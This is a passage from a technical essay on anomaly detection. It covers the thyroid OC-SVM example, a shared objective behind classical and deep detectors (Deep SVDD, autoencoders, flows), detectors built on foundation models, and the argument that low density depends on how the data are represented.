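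The 2021 review's definition answers part of Foorthuis's complaint that the three types overlap, because a group that is odd only in its context has a low joint density given that context. The analyst still has to choose the context variable and decide which observations belong together, as in the 2009 survey.

Ruff and colleagues also distinguish low-level anomalies from semantic ones, a distinction that became important with deep learning. A low-level anomaly differs in details such as edges, textures or characters, like a cut in a carpet or a typing error in a word. A semantic anomaly differs in meaning, like a dog among photographs of cats or a news article filed under the wrong topic.

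Semantic anomalies are hard to detect because similarity in the raw data may not reflect similarity in meaning. A white cat may share more pixels with a white dog than with a black cat, and two photographs with similar backgrounds can have similar pixel values even if they show different animals. To separate dogs from cats, a detector needs features such as whiskers, slit pupils and the shape of the snout, which are hard to learn from unlabelled images.

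In principle the formula still gives the right answer. If P+ is the distribution of cat photographs, a clear photograph of a dog has a density of practically zero, however cat-like its colours are. But an estimate of P+ may give the dog a higher density. Kernel density estimation, for instance, gives some density to everything near a training record, and the dog photograph may be close to a cat photograph in pixel values. Ruff and colleagues list the definition of anomalies in high-dimensional spaces among the open questions, since even a perfectly known density can be a poor guide there.

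### The thyroid example

Ruff and colleagues work through a medical example with 3,772 patient records, each with six measurements. Of these, 93 (about 2.5%) are labeled "anomalous". The researchers use 60% of the records for training, 10% for choosing the settings (validation), and 30% for the final test, with the same proportion of anomalies in each part.

They choose the OC-SVM with a Gaussian similarity function, which is 1 for two identical records and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The setting γ (gamma) controls how quickly it falls. The setting ν (nu) limits the share of training records outside the boundary and approximates the false alarm rate α.

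They choose ν = 0.15 because they consider it worse to miss a sick patient than to send a healthy one for further tests. They also assume that about 12% of the population is at risk of thyroid dysfunction, and set ν slightly higher to allow for contamination.

The 12% is a weak basis for the choice. Ruff and colleagues cite the website thyroid.org for it. The American Thyroid Association's *Quick Facts About Thyroid Disease* (2026), a fact sheet from that site, gives "more than 12%" as the share of Americans who will develop a thyroid condition during their lifetime. The fact sheet estimates that 20 million Americans have some form of thyroid disease, about 6% of the population. Neither figure describes these patients, whose doctors had referred them to a clinic. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Thyroid Disease* (1986) traces the original databases to the Garavan Institute in Sydney.

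Ruff and colleagues try eleven values of γ and keep the one with the best AUC on the validation set, which contains nine labelled anomalies. Training the detector uses no labels, but the choice of γ depends on them. The best AUC is only 83.9%, and it occurs at the largest value of γ they tried. They take this as a sign that they should first have put the six measurements on similar scales.

The value ranges in KEEL's *Thyroid Disease (thyroid0387) data set*, a larger file of thyroid records, help explain the problem. Age runs from 0.01 to 0.97, presumably the age in years divided by 100, while the thyroid hormone T3 runs from 0.0005 to 0.18. Two patients fifty years apart differ by 0.5 in age, nearly three times the whole range of T3, so a detector that relies on distance would mostly be comparing ages.

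Ruff and colleagues fix this with robust scaling. For each measurement, they subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. A few extreme values have little effect on either number, so unnoticed anomalies in the training data do not distort the scale much. The validation AUC rises to 98.6%. On the test set, the AUC is 99.2%, with a false alarm rate of 14.8% and no misses.

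The test set has about 1,132 records, of which about 28 are anomalies. The percentages therefore correspond to roughly the following numbers of patients:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled anomalous | 28 | 0 |
| Labelled normal | 163 | 941 |

Only 28 of the 191 alarms are correct, or about 15%. This may be acceptable for a first screening, because the clinic would run further tests on 191 patients instead of 1,132 and still find all 28 it was looking for. It would be much less acceptable if every alarm led straight to treatment.

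Most of the false alarms may come from the choice of ν. An AUC of 99.2% means that, on average, about nine of the 1,104 normal records score higher than a randomly chosen anomaly. A stricter threshold might have removed many of the 163 false alarms while missing few or no patients, although the AUC doesn't show how low the lowest-scoring anomaly ranks.

A detector that missed one anomaly in ten over the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 28, so the absence of misses could be luck.

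The original data behind these records have three classes of patient: normal, hyperfunction and subnormal functioning. ODDS, the online library that supplied the records, labels only the hyperfunction class as anomalous and counts the other two as normal "because hyperfunction is a clear minority class". The 941 patients who raised no alarm may therefore include some whose thyroid was not working properly.

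Other researchers chose different classes as anomalies. OpenML, a site for sharing data sets, has a version with the same type of measurements that counts both the hyperfunction and subnormal classes as anomalous. *Supplementary Material for On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Campos, Zimek and colleagues, 2016) also treats every class other than normal as anomalous, which gives 534 anomalies among 7,200 records, or 7.4%. If the proportions are similar in the smaller file, nearly 190 of its "normal" patients have subnormal function, about twice the number of labelled anomalies.

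The highest AUC that Campos and colleagues report for any method is about 72%. They used 21 attributes and different methods, so the labels alone may not explain the gap between that figure and 99.2%.

### A general definition or a template

Under the formula, almost any region of the data space can be anomalous if P+, the law of normal behaviour, is chosen to be spread evenly over some area outside that region. The formula therefore rules out very little until P+ is specified, and specifying P+ requires some prior idea of which behaviour is normal. For example, the 2009 survey's computer worm is an anomaly only if P+ describes the traffic without the worm, and nothing in the formula justifies leaving it out.

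One could reply that general laws often leave some quantities to be specified in each case. Newton's second law, for example, relates force, mass and acceleration without specifying the force on any particular body. The definition also yields a testable prediction. Once the analyst has fixed P+ and α, a share α of new normal observations should raise an alarm. In the thyroid example, Ruff and colleagues aimed for about 15% and measured 14.8%.

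The comparison with physics is limited, however. A physicist can often measure a force without using Newton's law, for instance with a spring, but nothing in the thyroid measurements shows whether patients with subnormal function belong in P+. ODDS and OpenML classify these patients differently, and the detector's false alarm rate could match its target under either classification.

The formula is therefore more accurately called a template, but a useful one, because people can use it to identify what they disagree about. A bank's fraud and marketing departments might agree on the shopper's usual spending, and hence that $1,000 in July is improbable, and differ only on whether it is worth a phone call. If they disagreed about whether to compare the shopper with herself or with all customers, they would be disagreeing about P+. The 2009 survey makes it harder to separate improbability from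 relevance, because it treats relevance to the analyst as a key feature of anomalies.

Ruff and colleagues list thirteen properties of the data that an analyst may need to consider when filling in the template, including the number of features, the presence of clusters, changes over time and the rate of contamination. A newer approach makes the modelling choices once, in advance. *FoMo-0D* (2024) presents a detector for tables of data that its developers trained on artificial data sets, so that a user can apply it to a new table without training it or selecting a method. The developers still had to decide what normal data look like (they used mixtures of Gaussians) and which kinds of outliers to simulate. A hospital that applied such a detector to the thyroid records would not have to choose γ, but would still have to decide whether an alarm for a patient with subnormal function was correct.

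## How the 2021 review connects classical and deep methods

Choosing the normal law P+ still leaves an analyst with dozens of methods for estimating where it is concentrated. Ruff and colleagues list 32 of them in one table, from the bell curve to deep networks, and argue that they all solve versions of the same problem:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Reg

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training records, and θ is the set of numbers that training can adjust. The model f turns each record into a single number, and the loss ℓ turns that number into a penalty, using the label yᵢ if there is one. The first term is the average penalty over the data. Reg is the regularisation, an extra penalty or restriction that rules out solutions the analyst doesn't want.

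Suppose a machine gives the readings 4, 5 and 6, and an engineer fits a bell curve to them. The model is the height of the curve at each reading, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that height, so the loss is high where the curve is low. The average loss is smallest when the curve has a mean of 5 and a variance of 2/3, which are the mean and variance of the readings.

Ruff and colleagues distinguish five choices in any such method: the loss, the model, the feature map φ, the regularisation and the inference mode. The feature map determines what the model works on, which here is the raw readings. The engineer used no regularisation and kept only the best mean and variance, which is the frequentist inference mode. With three readings, many other bell curves fit almost as well. In the Bayesian mode, the engineer would average over all of them, giving more weight to those that fit better.

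An analyst can change one choice and keep the others. Ruff and colleagues are most interested in the effect of changing the feature map. They sort most methods into three groups: those that estimate a density, those that draw a boundary and those that reconstruct the data. Each group includes some methods that use raw data, some that use kernel features and some that use neural network features.

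### Density: from the bell curve to normalising flows

For records with several features, a Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix S, which holds the variance of each feature and shows how the features vary together. The negative logarithm of its density is a constant plus half the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

which measures how far a record is from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. For the two successive readings with a correlation of 0.9, D² is 2.4 for the pair (1.5, 1.5) and 45 for (1.5, −1.5), although both pairs are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense.

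The Gaussian fitted to the sixteen numbers has its only peak at its mean, 4.8, so it would rate a new value of 5 as almost perfectly normal, even though none of the sixteen lies between 2 and 10. Kernel density estimation avoids this problem by giving each training record its own bump. It also amounts to measuring the distance from a mean, after a change of feature map.

A kernel k(x, x′), such as exp(−(x − x′)²), measures how similar two records are. It has an implicit feature map φ, usually with infinitely many features, such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). Let μ now be the mean of the training records after this mapping. Since k(x, x) = 1, multiplying out the squared distance gives

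‖φ(x) − μ‖² = 1 − (2/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) + ‖μ‖².

Only the middle term depends on x, and its sum is the kernel density estimate at x, up to a constant factor. A record is therefore close to the mean of the mapped data exactly when its estimated density is high. With the sixteen numbers and the kernel above, the sum is at least 1 for every number in the data but about 0.0001 for a new value of 5, so 5 now looks extremely anomalous, although it was the most normal value under the Gaussian.

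Kernel estimates work fairly well with few features, but the amount of data they need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. Normalising flows are an attempt to get around this with a neural network that can run in both directions. The network maps each record x to a point z = φ(x), and training adjusts it so that the mapped records follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of a record is then

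p(x) = p_z(φ(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where p_z is the density of the simple distribution and |det J(x)| is the factor by which the network enlarges a small volume around x.

For example, if the network computes z = ln x, it maps 0.37 to −1 and 2.72 to 1. A standard Gaussian has the same density, 0.24, at −1 and 1. But the network stretches a short interval around 0.37 to 2.72 times its length and shrinks one around 2.72 to 0.37 times its length, so the density of x is about 0.66 at 0.37 and 0.09 at 2.72.

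This factor would generally be impractical to calculate for a photograph with a million values, so designers use layers for which J is a triangular matrix, whose determinant is the product of the numbers on its diagonal. Training uses the same negative logarithm as the engineer's bell curve. Because the network has to be reversible, it can't summarise a photograph in fewer numbers, even if far fewer would describe what the photograph shows. Ruff and colleagues also note that flows often assign high densities to anomalies.

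### Boundary: from the smallest sphere to Deep SVDD

Support vector data description (SVDD) skips the density and looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the data. With centre c and radius R, the objective is

minimise over c and R: R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²).

A record inside the sphere adds no penalty, and one outside adds a penalty equal to the amount by which its squared distance from the center exceeds R². The setting ν controls how many records stay outside. Increasing R² by a small amount raises the first term by that amount, but lowers the second term by 1/(νn) times as much for each record outside. With 1,000 records and ν = 0.05, the reduction is one fiftieth per record, so enlarging the sphere lowers the total as long as more than 50 records are outside. Therefore, at most 5% of the records end up outside.

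The R² term is again based on the assumption that anomalies are spread uniformly over the data space. Ruff and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the average loss from missing them is at most R².

A sphere around the raw data would fail on the 2009 survey's ring of clusters because it would also enclose the anomalies in the middle. The kernel version changes the formula only by replacing xᵢ with φ(xᵢ). A sphere in the kernel's feature space can correspond to a winding boundary in the original space, and this boundary can exclude the middle of the ring if the kernel is narrow enough. If the kernel is Gaussian, the result is equivalent to the OC-SVM from the thyroid example.

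The kernel version compares every record with every other, so 100,000 records produce a table of ten billion similarities. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel with a neural network and called the method Deep SVDD. Its simpler variant drops the radius and minimises the average squared distance from the centre:

minimise over ω: (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; ω) − c‖² + weight decay.

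The network's weights are ω, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new record is the squared distance from c to the network's output for that record. To map all the training records close to c, the network must extract features they share, so an anomaly that lacks those features should be mapped farther from c.

### How the sphere collapses

A network that maps every input to c would minimize the average distance, because every distance would be zero, but it would also give anomalies the same score of zero as every other input. The 2018 paper calls this hypersphere collapse. It can't happen with a fixed kernel, because training can't change the feature map.

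A network with one weight and one bias term, φ(x) = wx + b, can easily map every reading to the centre c. If c = 3, it does this with w = 0 and b = 3. Without the bias term, the network can only compute wx. For the readings 1 and 2, the average squared distance from the centre is then smallest at w = 1.8, which gives outputs of 1.8 and 3.6 and an average of 0.9.

Ruff and colleagues therefore leave bias terms out of the network. They also fix the centre c in advance, because otherwise training could set all the weights to zero and move c to the network's output. To choose c, they run the training data once through the untrained or pretrained network and average the outputs. They check that this average isn't the point to which a network with zero weights would map every input.

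The 2018 paper also warns against bounded activation functions, and the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) and *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) repeat the warning. The sigmoid, for example, never exceeds 1 and outputs almost exactly 1 for all large inputs, so later layers can use that constant in place of the missing bias term.

These rules prevent an exact collapse, but a network could still lose most of the differences between records. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) tested two penalties as alternatives in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*. One also trains the network on random noise, with a loss borrowed from classification, and the other penalises outputs that vary too little across a batch of records. Other remedies include adding a reconstruction term and keeping the network's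 weights frozen.

Deep SVDD keeps the model and loss of classical SVDD but changes both the feature map and the regularisation. A trainable feature map needs regularisation that the fixed one in classical SVDD did not.

*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) offers a solution that also links the boundary methods to the density methods. It uses flows whose volume factor is the same everywhere. With a standard Gaussian as the simple distribution, the negative log density of a record is ½‖φ(x)‖² − log |det J| plus a constant. The first term is half the Deep SVDD score with the centre at zero. The second term, −log |det J|, grows without limit as the network squeezes the data into a smaller volume.

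Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the network is φ(x) = wx. The Deep SVDD loss is then w², which is lowest at w = 0, where the network collapses and maps every input to 0. The flow's loss, leaving out the constant, is w²/2 − ln w. Its minimum is 0.5, at w = 1, and it rises to 2.3 at w = 0.1 and 4.6 at w = 0.01, growing without bound as w approaches 0.

### Reconstruction: from PCA to autoencoders

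Reconstruction methods compress each record, rebuild it and use the squared difference between the record and the copy as the score. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with a matrix W. For data with mean zero, the objective is

minimise over W: Σ ‖xᵢ − WᵀWxᵢ‖², where WWᵀ = I.

Multiplying by W reduces the record to a few numbers, and multiplying by Wᵀ expands them back to the record's original length. The condition WWᵀ = I keeps the chosen directions perpendicular and of length 1.

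If the training data lie along the line y = x, PCA with one component uses the direction (1, 1)/√2. It compresses the point (100, 100) to 141.4 and rebuilds it as (100, 100), so the error is zero. It compresses (1, −1) to 0 and rebuilds it as (0, 0), so the squared error is 1² + (−1)² = 2. If all the training points lie between (−3, −3) and (3, 3), then (100, 100) is more than thirty times as far from the centre as any of them, but it still has the lowest possible error.

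Whether this is a failure depends on what the detector is for. The detector that compared two thermometers in a room can still find a broken thermometer, but it would not raise an alarm if a fire made both read 100 degrees.

A Gaussian along the same line would flag both points. If the training data have a standard deviation of 2 along the line and 0.1 across it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 5,000 for (100, 100) and 200 for (1, −1). Ruff and colleagues include such a Gaussian in their table as probabilistic PCA. It uses the same line as PCA, and their scheme shows that the two methods differ in the model and the loss.

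An autoencoder replaces the two matrices with neural networks, an encoder φ and a decoder ψ:

minimise over ω: (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − ψ(φ(xᵢ))‖² + Reg.

An autoencoder's reconstructions can follow a curved surface instead of a straight line or plane. The usual regularisation is a bottleneck, where the encoder outputs fewer numbers than the record contains. Without any restriction, the autoencoder could copy every input perfectly, and all anomalies would have an error of zero. An encoder that gives the same output for every record is less of a risk than in Deep SVDD, because the best reconstruction would then be the average of the data, which is a poor copy of most records. The analyst has to choose a bottleneck size between these extremes, usually without labels to show which is best.

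If the encoder and decoder are linear, meaning that they only multiply by matrices, the best autoencoder rebuilds records from the same subspace as PCA, so it also gives (100, 100) an error of zero. It may still fail to find the individual PCA directions, as *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) explains. The error depends only on the product W₂W₁ of the decoder and encoder matrices. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged, so many different networks have the same error.

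This ambiguity is harmless in anomaly detection, since the score also depends only on the product. For an analyst who wants to interpret the directions, Kunin proves that penalising large weights removes the ambiguity. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that, under a suitable penalty, the best solutions also order the directions by importance, and that there are no inferior local minima where training could get stuck.

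The table shows the three groups with each kind of feature map. All nine methods use frequentist inference. For the spheres, multiplying the earlier objective by ν turns the R² term into the regularisation term νR².

| Method | Feature map | Model f(x) | Loss | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | raw data | density of one Gaussian | −log f | none |
| Kernel density estimation | kernel | exp(−‖φ(x) − μ‖²) | −log f | width of the kernel |
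| Normalising flow | neural network | p_z(φ(x)) · \|det J(x)\| | −log f | reversible layers, choice of p_z |
| Smallest sphere | raw data | ‖x − c‖² − R² | max(0, f) | νR² |
| SVDD | kernel | ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R² | max(0, f) | νR² |
| Deep SVDD with radius | neural network | ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R² | max(0, f) | νR², weight decay, measures against collapse |
| PCA | raw data | ‖x − WᵀWx‖² | f | WWᵀ = I |
| Kernel PCA | kernel | ‖φ(x) − WᵀWφ(x)‖² | f | WWᵀ = I |
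| Autoencoder | neural network | ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² | f | bottleneck or similar |

Researchers can use such a table to look for untried combinations. For example, kernel PCA measures its error in feature space, while a standard autoencoder measures it in the raw data, where shifting an image slightly may increase the error more than changing what the image shows. Ruff and colleagues ask whether autoencoders should also compare features, and cite work suggesting that this improves detection. They also found that methods for handling contaminated data were well developed for shallow detectors but rare for deep ones.

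The shared objective is weaker than the review's definition of an anomaly, though, because a method can fit the objective without estimating where normal data are dense. In Deep SVDD, for example, a low-density record doesn't have to be far from the centre, because the loss doesn't make the network preserve the densities of the original data. The review's table even includes an ordinary supervised classifier.

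### Labelled anomalies and borrowed ones

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD to the case where an expert has labelled a few records. Their method, Deep SAD, treats the n unlabelled records as before and adds a term for the m labelled ones:

(1/(n + m)) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ + weight decay.

The tilde marks a labelled record, and η sets how much the labels count. For a normal record, y is +1 and the loss term is the squared distance, as usual. For an anomaly, y is −1 and the loss term is 1 divided by the squared distance, so it is 100 at a squared distance of 0.01 and 0.01 at a squared distance of 100. Mapping everything to the centre no longer gives a loss of zero, because a labelled anomaly there would have a loss term of about a million (the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division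 by zero).

They had also tried subtracting the squared distance of each anomaly. That made training diverge, because the network could always lower the loss by sending the anomalies further away.

A conventional classifier relies on members of a class resembling each other. The 2019 paper argues that this is reasonable for normal records but not for anomalies, which can be odd in many unrelated ways. Deep SAD therefore pushes known anomalies away from the centre without grouping them together.

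To test this, the researchers took three image collections with ten classes each, treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, and drew the labelled anomalies from only one of the nine, so the other eight were new at test time. They repeated this for every combination of normal class and labelled anomaly class, or 90 experiments per collection for each share of labelled data. With few labels, an ordinary classifier did badly on the new kinds of anomaly, while Deep SAD handled them and still benefited from the labels, most clearly on CIFAR-10, the most complex collection. Shallow kernel methods did slightly better on small tables of data, but the researchers had tuned those methods on part of the test data.

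Deep SAD still builds in an assumption about what anomalies look like, because the network learns features that separate the labelled anomalies from the rest. If a clinic labelled only patients with an overactive thyroid, the network might get better at finding them without getting better at finding patients with subnormal function. Its results would also depend on the clinic's decision about which patients count as anomalous. In the 2019 experiments, detection improved as the labels covered more kinds of anomaly.

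Deep SAD and Deep SVDD share a model, so tools for one often work for the other. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) presents a way to calculate p-values for records that a detector has flagged. An ordinary p-value would be misleading because the detector selected the record for looking odd. Edgeworth made the same point about the digits of pi. The method corrects for this selection, assuming that the data are Gaussian and the trained network is piecewise linear. It works unchanged for Deep SAD, since the two detectors differ only in training.

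Analysts without any known anomalies can borrow examples from elsewhere. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors against large auxiliary collections of images or text. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general objective, which has the form

average over the training data of [L(f(x), y) + λ · average over the auxiliary data of L_OE].

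L is the loss for the original task, L_OE is the loss on the borrowed examples, and λ sets the balance between them. If the original task is to classify photographs of ten animals, L_OE is lowest when the classifier gives each animal a probability of 10% for a borrowed photograph. At test time, a photograph is then likely to be an anomaly if no animal gets a high probability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this significantly improved detection, including of anomalies unlike the borrowed examples.

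The borrowed examples are more realistic than random noise, but they are still a guess about the anomaly distribution P−. A network trained with holiday photographs may learn how carpets differ from beaches without getting better at finding a cut in a carpet. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative on MVTec-AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured goods with and without defects. It also reports that the approach has trouble when anomalies are subtle or normal data are very diverse.

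### Methods without a loss

Methods that don't minimise anything, such as LOF and other nearest-neighbour detectors, don't obviously fit the objective. Ruff and colleagues cover them in a short separate section, although these methods also look for dense regions of the data.

The nearest-neighbour method almost fits the scheme. In k-means clustering, which the review counts as a reconstruction method, training fits K prototypes, and a record's score is its squared distance to the nearest one. If there are as many prototypes as training records, each training record is its own prototype, and a new record's score is the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. But the training error is then zero, so there is nothing left to minimise.

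Isolation Forest, a method from 2008, is harder to fit in. It chooses a feature at random, cuts the data at a random point between the feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this within each part until every record is alone. Anomalies tend to take fewer cuts to isolate. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the first cut has a 97% chance (96/99) of falling between 4 and 100 and isolating 100, whereas isolating 2 takes at least two cuts.

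The method builds many such trees and calculates the score 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record and c is the typical number for a data set of that size. A record that needs the typical number of cuts has a score of 0.5, and one that needs far fewer cuts has a score close to 1. Because the cuts are random, training does not minimize a loss.

### Detectors built on foundation models

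By 2021, few researchers had combined distance-based methods with deep features, though Ruff and colleagues mention some hybrids that used pretrained networks. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for general use, have since made such hybrids popular for finding defects in images. One such model, DINOv2, learned visual features from unlabeled images.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the basic design of a detector that uses DINOv2. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The detector stores the vectors from a few images of defect-free products in a "memory bank". It then compares each patch of a new image with the most similar one in the bank by cosine distance, which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.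 The image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of these distances.

The detector uses DINOv2 without training it for the product in question, so the feature map can't collapse. In the review's terms, the detector has a neural feature map and a nearest-neighbour model but no loss. It has no parameters to estimate, so there is no inference mode to choose.

Other recent detectors fit better. *What Remains Normal?* (2026) selects a limited number of references instead of storing every patch. It uses greedy k-center, which tries to leave no candidate far from its nearest reference. This is close to k-means, but the loss depends on the worst candidate instead of the average. The detector builds five banks this way for each of four DINOv2 layers, takes the median of the five nearest distances and averages the result over the layers. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet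 Process Mixture* (2025) applies a classical density model to the features of a pretrained network. The model is a sum of simple distributions, and the data help determine how many it contains.

| Choice | Basic memory bank | *What Remains Normal?* | Dirichlet process mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | frozen DINOv2 | four layers of frozen DINOv2 | pretrained DINO |
| Model | distance to nearest stored patch | median nearest distance over five banks | density of a mixture |
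| Loss | none | largest distance from a candidate to its nearest reference | negative log density |
| Regularisation | none | limit on the number of references | prior on the clusters |
| Inference mode | does not arise | frequentist | Bayesian |

The scheme therefore fits the mixture easily and the selected banks if read loosely, while the basic design is a borderline case, as nearest-neighbour methods are in the review. The scheme also gives little prominence to choices that matter a great deal in practice, such as the rule for combining patch scores, which depends on an assumption about how large a defect is likely to be. If an image has 6,400 patches, averaging the largest 1% of distances means averaging 64 patches. A defect that fills all 64 keeps its full score, but one that fills a single patch contributes only a sixty-fourth of its distance.

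The choice of reference images matters even more. *When More References Hurt* (2026) studies photographs of steel, with two checked images and eight unchecked ones. The checked images supply 12,800 patches, and the unchecked ones could add another 51,200. But if an unchecked image contains a scratch and its patches enter the bank, a similar scratch on a new sheet will be close to a stored patch and get a low anomaly score. A single bad patch can therefore be enough to hide a defect, whereas one bad record among thousands has little effect on the mean of a Gaussian.

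*Anomalous Samples for Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds a second bank, which holds patches from known defects, and also scores a new image by its similarity to them. The method assumes that future defects will resemble known ones, which Deep SAD was designed to avoid assuming. This may be sensible in a factory where the same machine keeps making the same kind of scratch, but it doesn't help detect a new kind of fault.

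*AnomalyVFM* (2026), by contrast, turns vision foundation models into zero-shot detectors, which need no reference images of the product. The sum in the review's objective therefore includes no records from the user's own task. As with *FoMo-0D*, the detector's standard for what is normal has to come from its developers' data and choices. A factory whose sound products have an unusual pattern of scratches has no reference images to correct that standard.

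## Why low density may not mean anomalous

Many of the difficulties so far come from estimating the normal law, P+. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that even a detector with a perfect estimate of P+ might not find the anomalies, because a density depends on how somebody chose to describe the data.

### One data set, two sets of anomalies

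Suppose X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and an analyst wants to flag the 10% of values with the lowest density. The density is 1 throughout this range, so it gives no reason to flag one value rather than another.

Now suppose the instrument records X² instead. Squaring crowds small values together and spreads large ones out. Values from 0 to 0.1 move to between 0 and 0.01, while those from 0.9 to 1 move to between 0.81 and 1. Each interval still holds a tenth of the observations, but the second is nineteen times as long, so its density is much lower and the detector flags every x above 0.9. If the instrument records √X, the large values are crowded together instead, and the detector flags every x below 0.1.

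| Recorded value | Density at the point that corresponds to x | Least dense 10% |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | undetermined |
| X² | 1/(2x) | x above 0.9 |
| √X | 2√x | x below 0.1 |

The two flagged sets have no value in common, even though the data and α are the same in each row and anyone can recover X exactly from X² or √X.

Density falls wherever a change of description stretches the scale, which is also why normalising flows need their volume factor. Converting dollars to cents stretches the whole scale by the same factor, so the ranking of points by density stays the same. The robust scaling in the thyroid example also changed every density by the same factor, so it could not have changed which patients had the lowest true density.

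Uneven stretching is common, though, because analysts often replace amounts of money with their logarithms. Suppose the natural logarithms of a customer's payments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the median payment is $100. With α = 5%, the normal region runs from about $14 to $710 if the bank measures density on the logarithmic scale, but from about $2.60 to $519 if it measures density per dollar. The bank would therefore flag a $10 payment only on the logarithmic scale, and a $600 payment only on the dollar scale.

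Le Lan and Dinh compare anomaly detection with classification. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after conversion to another file format, so a perfect classifier should give the same answer for both files. They propose that anomaly detection should meet the same standard, so that with unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, no continuous one-to-one change in how the data are represented would affect the result.

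They then prove how badly density fails this requirement. For any continuous score that never falls below some positive number, there is a description of the data under which each point's density equals that score. The construction changes only one feature, stretching it where the density is higher than the desired score and compressing it where the density is lower. Someone could use it to give a chosen group of ordinary payments the lowest density.

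Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help either if the data have at least two features. Le Lan and Dinh show that a continuous one-to-one change can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the distribution of the data unchanged. They transform the data to make them uniform, rotate a small disc containing both points by a half turn that tapers to zero at the disc's edge, and then undo the first transformation. The rotation preserves area, so the transformed data stay uniform. Knowing that a network's outputs follow a Gaussian is therefore not enough to determine which records belong near its centre.

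Le Lan and Dinh accept that deliberate tampering, like scrambling the bank's records, is rare, but point out that cameras and image processing also transform data in ways that few users fully understand. In one of their examples, almost all of an image's 15,625 pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most viewers would pick out the white pixels. But each pixel is a point in a space of red, green and blue values, where the near-blacks fill a thousand times the volume of the whites. Since near-black pixels are also about a thousand times as common as white ones, the two have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black.

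Their standard may still be too strict. An engineer may have good reason to treat a one-volt difference as equally important anywhere on the scale, which would make density per volt a sensible measure. But the engineer would get that reason from knowing the equipment, not from the readings alone.

Choosing a scale also means guessing how anomalies are distributed. Ranking by low density is best when anomalies are uniform, but values that are uniform on the scale of X² have a density of 2x on the scale of X. An analyst who ranks by the density of X² is therefore guessing that anomalies tend to be large, while one who uses √X is guessing that they tend to be small. If the analyst instead states the guess as a density p− and ranks by the ratio p−/p+, the ranking is the same on every scale, because changing the scale divides both densities by the same factor.

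Using probabilities instead of densities still requires choosing how to divide the data into bins. Ten equal-width bins of X each hold 10% of the observations, but if X² is divided the same way, the first bin holds about 32% and the last about 5%. Le Lan and Dinh make a similar point about text, where the probabilities depend on how the text is divided into units.

### The most probable point and the usual ones

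Another objection applies even if everyone agrees on the scale. A machine might have 100 independent sensors whose readings each follow a standard Gaussian. The joint density is highest at the origin, where every reading is 0. At a distance of 10 from the origin, it is lower by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

Yet more than 99% of the samples lie between 8 and 12 units from the origin, and the chance of a sample falling within 1 unit of it is about 2 in 10^80. This is because, in 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 10 has 10^100 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, which far outweighs the lower density farther out.

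The level set for α = 5% is a ball of radius 11.2 around the origin, so the detector accepts a hundred zeros as the most normal reading, although an engineer would suspect that the data logger had failed. Accepting the middle of the ball is defensible if anomalies are uniformly distributed, because less than one part in 10^14 of the ball's volume lies within 8 units of the origin, and excluding that region would catch almost none of them. This defence does not cover a failed logger, whose readings are not uniform.

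Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether observations belong to the typical set, a concept from information theory. The entropy H is the average value of −log p(x) under the normal law. A batch of M observations is typical if

|(1/M) Σ (−log p(xₘ)) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For a single observation from the 100 sensors, the left side is |100 − r²|/2, where r is the distance from the origin. It is 0 at a distance of 10 and 50 at the origin, so the test rejects the hundred zeros.

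Typicality deals with the zeros but still depends on how the data are described, as Le Lan and Dinh point out. When X is uniform, every value is perfectly typical. If the analyst records X² and flags the least typical 10%, the test flags x below 0.1, the opposite end from the one the density rule flags. If the analyst records (1 − X)², it flags x above 0.9.

### Clothing and digits

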